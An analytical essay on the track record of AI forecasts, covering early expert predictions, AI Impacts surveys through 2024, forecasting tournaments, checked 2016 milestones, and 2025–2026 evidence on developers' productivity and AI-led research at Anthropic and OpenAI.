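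Surveys should suffer less from this, because people answer whether or not they have anything surprising to say. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people, and estimated that surveys gave dates about a decade later. Three of the surveys fell within the range of the statements. Of the other four, three gave dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, and one gave a date 2 years earlier. These four differences average about ten years, or about five without the 23-year gap. That gap came from a survey of people mostly outside AI, for whom the dataset had very few statements to compare. AI Impacts also counted Kruel's interviews as both surveys and statements. Elsewhere it puts the difference at less than a decade, which seems the safer estimate.

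Surveys could also be biased by who chooses to work on AI. Someone who thinks AI is hopeless is unlikely to spend a career on it, so the people who know most about the field are probably more optimistic than equally well-informed outsiders would be. In forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts treats this gap of nearly two decades as a rough upper limit on how much more biased AGI researchers are than other AI researchers, but concedes that AGI researchers may know something their colleagues don't.

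### Why early forecasts were too early

The early forecasts had large errors, nearly all in the same direction. Some of the usual explanations account for only the size of the errors or only their direction.

Armstrong and Sotala emphasised the lack of feedback. Psychologists have found that experts do best when their tasks are repetitive, can be broken into parts, and soon show them whether they were right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain finds out the next day, and can compare hundreds of such forecasts with what happened. Someone who forecasts when human-level machine intelligence will arrive may make only one forecast, and may die before it can be checked. AI forecasting clearly met only one of the favourable conditions on the list Armstrong and Sotala used, which was that people expect some errors.

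This is a good reason to expect large errors, but it doesn't explain why the forecast dates were too early. The 95 forecasts can't be used to test it either, because none of the forecasters was getting useful feedback on this question. A better test would compare each person's forecast for human-level machine intelligence with their forecasts of events that had since happened, such as a machine winning at chess. Readers suggested this to Armstrong when he first published the data. In 2014 he and his colleagues scored Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions, but one person's record isn't enough to tell whether feedback helps forecasters in general.

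Armstrong and colleagues also found that credentials were a poor guide to accuracy. They argued that the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider to AI, but was not. The two cases show how hard it would have been to pick the right expert at the time, but they were chosen because they are famous and can't prove that outsiders forecast better.

The need for new ideas is a more specific explanation. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that hard work and money reliably produce, from insight. Managers can estimate quite well how long other people's projects will take, and even video games, which involve a lot of creative work, usually come out reasonably close to the planned date. But mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, because nobody knows what idea the proof needs.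 Anyone who forecasts AI from the price of computing assumes that it requires only grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that forecasters often don't argue for that assumption.

They suggest checking a trend by imagining that history had gone differently. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip, would probably have held in any world with a market economy and no great catastrophe. Hanson's model, which dates the next technological revolution from the timing of earlier ones, including farming and industry, does much worse on this check, because a different climate or less coal in Europe could have shifted those dates by centuries. The check shows what a trend depends on, but it can't show that computing power is enough to produce intelligence.

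When a forecast depends on an idea nobody has had yet, its date is uncertain, and it will be too early if the forecaster doesn't notice that the idea is missing. Someone who believes that only programming remains will count the time it takes and leave out the years spent looking for a better method. The first-step fallacy is a mistake of this kind. The best support for this explanation is that Moravec's forecasts of the price of computing were far more accurate than his forecasts about robots.

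Selection bias explains why the forecasts tended to be too early, even if most researchers were not too optimistic. The gap between surveys and public statements supports this explanation, as does the contrast between Michie's respondents and the six early forecasters. But these comparisons suggest a bias of only a decade or two, while several of the early forecasts were at least thirty years too early. Most of Michie's respondents were also wrong, even though they had not volunteered their views.

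Quotation out of context explains part of the early forecasters' bad reputation but little of their error. The *Life* quotation is the clearest example, since it probably got into the data through the entry for Darrach. Muehlhauser often found that later accounts differed from the original sources, and he pointed out that the searchers had not consulted the originals for much of the dataset. But Simon and Newell's chess forecast and Minsky's 1967 forecast were wrong even as originally stated.

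Of these explanations, selection bias and forecasters' failure to notice missing ideas have the most evidence. The lack of feedback probably made both worse, because forecasters could not quickly discover that they had overlooked something.

### Forecasts of other technologies

Forecasts of other technologies show whether people were unusually bad at forecasting AI. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to studying the future, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had eight experts score the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

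Each judge rated every forecast on a scale from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45 of the 100 passed. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication passed, while no other field did better than 50 per cent. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives in mining.

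Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considered whether they had been that confident. Kahn and Wiener also published a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept even bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one on imply a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that. If so, they were very overconfident, and AI researchers were not the only experts of the period who expected too much.

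The scoring has some weaknesses. Nobody asked other well-informed people in 1967 to judge the same 100 innovations, so it is hard to tell how difficult the forecasts were. The judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted, partly because the wording was often vague. One forecast was for "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost any new exercise machine could satisfy.

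Albright explains the success of computing forecasts by a cycle in which falling costs let more people experiment with a technology, and their experiments help keep costs falling. This fits the accuracy of forecasts based on computing trends, including Moravec's hardware dates. But the successful forecasts were mostly about what people would do with computers and communication networks, so their success is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of human-level machine intelligence.

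The economist John Kay drew a seemingly opposite lesson from the work of Kahn's institute. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) argued that anyone who had projected the pace of change forward from 1966 would have expected too much progress in almost every field, including transport and new materials. Electronics was the one large field where they would have expected too little.

Albright and Kay can both be right, because Kahn and Wiener forecast only that innovations would arrive by 2000. Such a forecast counts as correct whether the innovation arrives in 1975 or 1999, so faster progress than expected could only help their score in computing. If they had named a year for each innovation, some of their best forecasts might have been too late.

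## Surveys and forecasts since 2016, and errors in the other direction

The 95 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala studied came mostly from people who had chosen to publish a date. Since 2016, AI Impacts has instead sent its surveys to every researcher it could reach who had recently published at certain leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions stayed the same from round to round. The researchers' predicted dates for human-level machine intelligence moved much earlier after 2022. Over the same years, forecasters often predicted scores on particular tests that were lower than the machines achieved, the opposite of Simon and Minsky's mistake.

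### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked when it would be feasible. It told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. It also told them to consider feasibility rather than adoption by employers, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. AI Impacts asked separately about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

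| Asked | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the dates for the first three rounds. AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, about 21 months after the researchers answered. Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian news site, reports that 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 replies, and that AI Impacts kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

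In 2016 researchers put the even-chance date for HLMI 45 years away, and in December 2024 they put it 18 years away. Eight years of that 27-year drop come from the passage of time, and the other 19 come from researchers moving the date earlier. They moved it by only one year between 2016 and the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by 18 years over the next two and a half years.

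A low response rate matters most if people's opinions affect whether they reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports that in 2023 researchers with first degrees from Asia were less likely than average to reply. They also expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents, so more replies from them would have made the overall forecast slightly earlier. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses. Grace still describes the forecasts as rough estimates.

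### How the dates depend on the calculation

Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10 per cent chance within 5 years, 50 per cent within 20 and 90 per cent within 60. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The even-chance years in the table are the years when the average reaches 50 per cent, not the middle answers of the group. For example, if three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, and 2047 is the group's even-chance year.

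Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging need judgement. These judgements can change the forecast considerably. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answer for an even chance of full automation is 100 years, or 2116, while the averaged curve gives 2136. Part of that difference probably also comes from how the survey asked the question.

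AI Impacts gave a random half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years. It gave the other half fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for probabilities. The two groups should therefore have held much the same opinions, but in 2023 the people who supplied years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, and those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, and AI Impacts weights them equally.

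This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the date between 2022 and 2023. The shift was still real, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years, and even the later of the two 2023 answers was earlier than the combined 2022 answer. Comparisons between rounds are therefore more reliable than any single date.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. An even chance of full automation should therefore come no later than an even chance of HLMI. In 2023 it came 69 years later, and in 2024 it came 56 years later. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants answered about HLMI and others about full automation, so the gap does not show that individual researchers contradicted themselves.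 In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation, with the groups again chosen at random.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. The assumption that science continues without major disruption may contribute, because AI Impacts stated it only before the HLMI question. Someone who feared a war or a ban on AI research could ignore that risk when forecasting HLMI but include it when forecasting full automation. Such a disruption would have to be both very likely and very long to delay an even chance by 69 years, so this can explain only a small part of the gap.

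The order of the questions may matter more. Respondents first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and only then gave a date for full automation. Someone who has just pictured a difficult operation, or a job no machine seems close to doing, is likely to give a later date than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract.

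Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, suggest from their trials of the questions that people may also read the two terms differently. "Occupation" may suggest physical work more strongly than "task" does. The respondents' own examples count against this. When AI Impacts sorted the occupations that people named as likely to be among the last to be automated, the largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Few of those jobs require manual skill. Respondents may also have thought about when employers would replace people, despite instructions not to. This explanation seems more plausible, since people associate employers, licences and trade unions with occupations but not with tasks.

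The researchers' answers to another question seem to support the earlier date. AI Impacts asked them how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. If a researcher thinks the area has covered 40 per cent of the distance in six years, the other 60 per cent would take nine at that rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But the respondents had typically worked in their area for only five years, and HLMI would require every area, including the slowest, to reach human level.

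The gap makes it hard to say when AI researchers expect human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they clearly expect it sooner than they used to. From 2022 to 2024, the lead time roughly halved for both HLMI, from 38 years to 18, and full automation, from 142 years to 74.

### How the milestones of 2016 turned out

The 2016 respondents also forecast dates for narrower achievements, and many of these forecasts can now be checked. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Because a task may have become feasible some time before it was publicly demonstrated, the table, if anything, understates how late some of the forecasts were.

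| Task | Even-chance date given in 2016 | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 | About 1 year too late |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Language models did so for major languages by about 2023 | About 1 year too late |
| Write simple Python programs from a description | About 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 | About 3 years too late |
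| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | GPT-4 did so in 2023 | About 3 years too late |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | A DeepSeek model outscored them on a past paper in 2025 | About 25 years too late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | No robot did so by then | Too early |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Driverless trucks began carrying freight on some Texas roads in 2025 | Open |

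Forecasts a few years ahead were quite good. The large error was in competition mathematics, which researchers expected to be extremely hard and placed more than thirty years away. The clearest error in the other direction was in folding shirts, which they expected to be easy. Both errors are further examples of Moravec's paradox.

The DeepSeek result calls for some caution because the competition had already taken place and the developers may have had access to solutions. But in July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard on new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a comparable contest for school pupils. The Putnam forecast would be more than twenty years too late even excluding DeepSeek's score.

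Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 of the 2016 tasks with those in the later surveys and found that, despite the early successes, 15 had moved later and only three earlier. Some of the shift was reasonable, because a task that machines have not done by the predicted date needs a new date. Some of it may come from the method. The curve that AI Impacts fits to each answer begins at the time of the survey, so it can never show that a task is already finished. If most respondents think a machine can already write a school essay and a few do not, the averaged curve still gives a date in the future.

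In 2023 respondents still placed a few tasks decades ahead, and some of those dates already look too cautious. They gave 22 years, or 2045, for proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. By 2026 AI systems were proving results that mathematicians had left open, though only editors can settle which of the proofs belong in top journals. Respondents gave 27 years, or 2050, for solving problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carried a $1 million reward.

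### Tournaments and panels

AI researchers might be poor forecasters, so it is useful to compare them with people experienced in forecasting. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid experienced forecasters to predict how well AI would do on four tests by June 2022. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compared their predictions with the results. On a set of mathematics competition problems, the forecast was about 13 per cent and the best result was 50 per cent. On a broad test of school and professional knowledge, the forecast was 57 per cent and the result was 67 per cent. The forecasters were slightly too optimistic about a test in which attackers subtly alter images to fool a program, predicting 70 per cent when the best system reached 67 per cent.

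Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, ran a longer tournament on AI progress for Open Philanthropy. Javier Prieto analysed it in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), when 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare systems. They had overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

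The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, held a tournament in 2022 comparing specialists with "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. In 2025 it reported the probabilities each group had given to results that AI had since achieved.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
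|---|---|---|
| The best score on the mathematics test | 21% | 9% |
| The best score on the broad knowledge test | 25% | 7% |
| The best score on a reading test with long passages | 44% | 20% |
| A gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad | 9% | 2% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the group with the better general record underestimated it more. On the Olympiad alone, a reader who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the specialists by nearly 4 to 1, because they gave the outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent and the other group gave it 2.3 per cent. The same few language models produced most of the results in the four rows, so the rows should not be counted as four separate failures.

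The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of specialists several times a year. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best system to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems in a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one quarter's problems, reaching the level expected for 2030 about five years early. The scoring rule slightly exaggerates the experts' error, because the test gets new problems each quarter and one high score settles the question even if later problems are harder.

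A forecast can be far off about a score but only slightly off about timing. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits a trend to the time horizons of leading models released before coding agents became common, then compares it with eight later models. All eight beat the trend, and the typical one could handle tasks 3.6 times as long as predicted. If the earlier trend doubled about every seven months, a factor of 3.6 is not quite two doublings, so the models were only about 13 months ahead of the trend. The same applies to many of the test scores. A forecaster who expected 13 per cent and saw 50 may have been only two or three years wrong about when machines would reach 50.

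The choice of questions also affects the record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, reviews a survey that helps to track the view that automating AI research will lead to a surge in capabilities. Its questions therefore concentrate on the skills such a surge would need. How well a forecaster does on them may reveal little about the future of nursing or building work.

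### Disagreement in 2026

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median forecast for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To meet its definition of AGI, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that this has happened.

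The 2050 estimate is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. For someone who held both median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be half of that, or 40 per cent, and would reach 50 per cent some years later. The Institute's 2050 is therefore not directly comparable with AI Impacts' 2042, also because HLMI, unlike AGI in the Institute's sense, includes physical work.

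An early report of another of the panel's results seemed to give a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Readers objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, and the Institute corrected the wording. It had asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, from several, as the closest match to the world in 2030, and the average answer was 23 per cent. This is not the probability of rapid progress, because someone who is certain that 23 out of 100 panellists will choose that scenario could also be certain that most will not.

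In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Helping is easier than solving, but 2040 is still ten years earlier than the even-chance date from AI Impacts' respondents in 2023. Murphy and colleagues also find that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts are of much slower progress than leaders of AI companies suggest when they warn of imminent superintelligence. According to Portfolio.hu, the general public predicted slower progress than the experts in 71 per cent of the forecasts.

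Metaculus gives much earlier dates than the panel. In July 2026 its median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Both dates had moved later since 2025. The median for the general system was roughly 2031 at the start of that year, so it moved later about as fast as time passed, even though test scores were rising rapidly. Besides scoring well on tests, the system must pass a long Turing test with hostile questioners and assemble a complicated model car, and the robotics requirement is probably the main reason for the delay. Somebody also has to run all the tests on a single system, which no company has much reason to do.

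Small polls produce the widest spread of forecasts. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five. Yet 52 per cent thought AGI would require a fundamental discovery. If none of those 52 per cent were among the people who thought AGI existed, at least 18 per cent of all respondents must have expected both the discovery and AGI within five years.

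The poll had so few respondents that it is weak evidence of how common each opinion is, but it does show that researchers now disagree about whether the event has happened as well as about when it will. A reasonable person could say it has happened under the poll's definition. As of October 2026, it clearly has not happened under AI Impacts' definition, because machines cannot do every physical task better and more cheaply than people.

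### Whether the dates for human-level work are now too late

If forecasters keep underestimating machines' test scores, their dates for when machines will do all human work may also be too late, because the same people made both kinds of forecast from the same view of the field. An expert who expected programming systems to take until 2030 to reach a level they reached in 2025 presumably relied on that view when predicting AGI in 2050.

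AI Impacts' date for HLMI moved earlier in every round, which also suggests that its earlier forecasts were too late. Forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they should make any revision they can foresee at once. But three moves are too few to prove a bias, especially when the first was only one year and the other two may both be reactions to ChatGPT. The Metaculus dates then moved later, so forecasters were not always revising in one direction.

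There are good reasons not to assume that forecasts of when machines will match human intellectual work are as far off as forecasts of benchmark scores. Researchers build benchmarks for skills that are easy to mark, and companies then work hard to raise the scores. Skills that are hard to mark get less attention, and progress on them may be slower. Dreyfus's tree climber would also have beaten many forecasts of height gained per hour, without being on a route to the moon. The tournament results fit this concern, since forecasters somewhat overestimated the economic measures but underestimated the test scores.

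Another reason is that HLMI, by definition, requires machines to do every task, so it arrives only when they can do the last one. Suppose machines will be able to write software in 2030, do legal work in 2035 and rewire old houses in 2060. If software and law each arrive five years early, HLMI still arrives in 2060. Faster progress on the earlier tasks changes the HLMI forecast only if it also reveals something about the later ones.

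This argument is weaker than it looks, because the surprises came partly in tasks that researchers had placed near the end. In 2023 they expected machines to wire a new house in 17 years, to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19 and to prove publishable theorems in 22. Mathematics has since clearly moved ahead of wiring. If theorems and papers are no longer the obstacle, the slowest of the three tasks is wiring, which they expected by 2040. That would bring their date for HLMI forward from 2047 by a few years, not decades, and only if their wiring estimate is right. Their record on robots gives little reason to think that estimate was too late.

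The test scores are much more relevant to the Institute's definition of AGI, which excludes physical occupations. Programming and mathematics are large parts of some of the jobs it covers, and experts have expected progress in both to come later than it did. A forecast of 2050 for AGI under this definition therefore looks more likely to be too late than too early, though how much too late depends on how well success in tests carries over to everyday work.

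## Work shared with AI systems, 2022 to 2026, and the forecasts drawn from it

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people began doing part of their work with a language model. Researchers could then measure how much these models helped with real work, instead of guessing from test scores. The same measurements help to show whether we are still in the interim period of human-computer collaboration that Licklider predicted in 1960. He expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, so the period ends when AI systems can do those jobs without people. It never properly began if a person working with a computer does no better than the person or the computer alone.

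### What controlled trials found

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results were also better for creating things, such as text, than for making decisions.

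A person who checks a program's answers can make the results worse. Suppose the program is right in 90 cases out of 100. If the person corrects 5 of the 10 mistakes but overrules 8 of the 90 right answers, the pair is right only 87 times. Chess players working with computers eventually had the same problem. But most of the 106 experiments tested older programs that gave a single recommendation, so they are weak evidence about language models that people can question and correct.

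METR ran a randomised trial of newer tools between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source software they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

METR (2026) described a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first trial finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, and the 47 new developers finished them 4 per cent faster. Both margins of error are wide enough to include no effect.

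METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those METR asked said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. For example, a developer might have eight five-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and two tasks that take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 44, but if the developer held back the two longer tasks, the trial would show no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. It thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

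Surveys avoid this difficulty but depend on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3, meaning their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. The median for value was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the wording. The answers can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher may use it to build a chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day, even though the project hardly needed it.

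Even the lower figures may be too high. About 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported less benefit than any other group. Seven people put the value of their work at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could find public results from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### More code than finished software

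Field studies show a similar gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. A study by He and colleagues (2026) also found that coding activity rose much more than finished output.

The arithmetic that limited the gain from automating Licklider's clerical work can explain much of this. If coding is a share *c* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *c* + *c*/*s*) times faster. A rise of 180 per cent makes *s* 2.8, so if coding is about 36 per cent of the job, the whole job becomes 1.3 times faster. At that share, even instant coding would make the whole job only about 1.6 times faster until AI also speeds up testing, reviewing and deciding what to build. The calculation assumes that more activity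 means faster coding, which is generous because some of the extra code may be useless.

Employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have run into the same limit. Human code review has become the bottleneck there, according to The Decoder. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees responded by building tools to track the agents, and hiring managers began to value judgement more and technical expertise less.

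Wilmers and colleagues also found that individual employees produced more after adopting new AI tools than before. Comparing employees with themselves is better than comparing keen users with everyone else, but it does not prove that the tools caused the whole rise, because people may adopt a tool just when they have work that suits it. Anthropic also sells the tools it studied.

### What the laboratories report about their own research

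AI research is the work that matters most for forecasts, because machines that speed it up could make their successors arrive sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

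Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Subtracting the share Claude led leaves roughly two-thirds of the work, on which people and AI were collaborating closely.

Anthropic produced these figures by having its own models rate internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company admits the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Licklider foresaw part of this problem when he predicted that the contributions of people and computers would blend so completely in many operations that they would be hard to separate. For example, a model that reads a chat log may credit Claude with a solution that a researcher had suggested in person.

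OpenAI announced a different milestone the same month. In the autumn of 2025 it had set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the goal has been met. By that account the forecast's timing was right, but OpenAI chose the target, built the system and judged the result.

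In six months of OpenAI's data, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI program decided which tasks counted as successes, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day a researcher worked, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

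The table compares Licklider's division of labour with what the two companies report.

| Job | Licklider's forecast | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | People, at least in the early years | People set OpenAI's research priorities |
| Forming hypotheses | People | Mostly people, to judge by how little high-level planning OpenAI's agents do |
| Testing and calculating | Computers | Mostly agents, with frequent human help on long tasks |
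| Judging results | People | People decide which results OpenAI pursues |
| Handling unlikely events | People | Programs flag about 100,000 agent records a week at Anthropic and pass about 50 to people |

The last row now differs most from the forecast. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, far too many for people to watch. A person now sees a strange event only if a program has flagged it first.

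### Outside checks

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether agents could do research without this help. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. This fits the companies' reports, in which people supply the judgement. But the test covered only two papers, and researchers are not neutral judges of rival answers to their own questions.

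METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much larger check, followed in November. It drew on eleven weeks inside the company, with access to unreleased models' scores and about fifteen interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

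METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models comes mainly from an index that combines many test scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was.

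METR was confident that the company had not simply increased its training computing power faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 1). In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

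The difference between 12 and 1.8 is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on what researchers say about their own speed. METR had similarly doubted, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, whether Anthropic could base claims about its models on a survey of 16 employees. METR added that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

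Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR took no payment and reached its own conclusions, so its estimate is still better evidence than Anthropic's index.

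METR also disagreed with Anthropic about an earlier set of models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Whether the interim is still running

On this evidence, Licklider's interim had not ended by late 2026, even at the companies that have gone furthest in automating their own work. METR's interviewees said that research advances mainly through people using AI, and McCandlish summarises METR's findings as showing that AI alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

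The work that Claude "leads" is the hardest to classify. Licklider excluded systems in which people only do what engineers failed to automate, and a person who supervises an agent might be doing only that. Supervision at AL4 would include a researcher who chooses the problem and sends back a poor answer, and who is clearly a partner. It would also include one who approves whatever the agent produces, and who is therefore not a partner. The interim could end in part of a laboratory before any of the work there reaches AL5, and Anthropic's index would not show it.

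Outside the laboratories, people mostly use AI in shorter exchanges. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that people worked jointly with Claude in just over half of its chats, whereas companies that build Claude into their own software mostly hand over whole tasks. Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. According to Anthropic, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work by its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly all users therefore still returned to the agent within the hour, which is close to the real-time exchange Licklider wanted. These figures come from one company's customers and were already old by the autumn.

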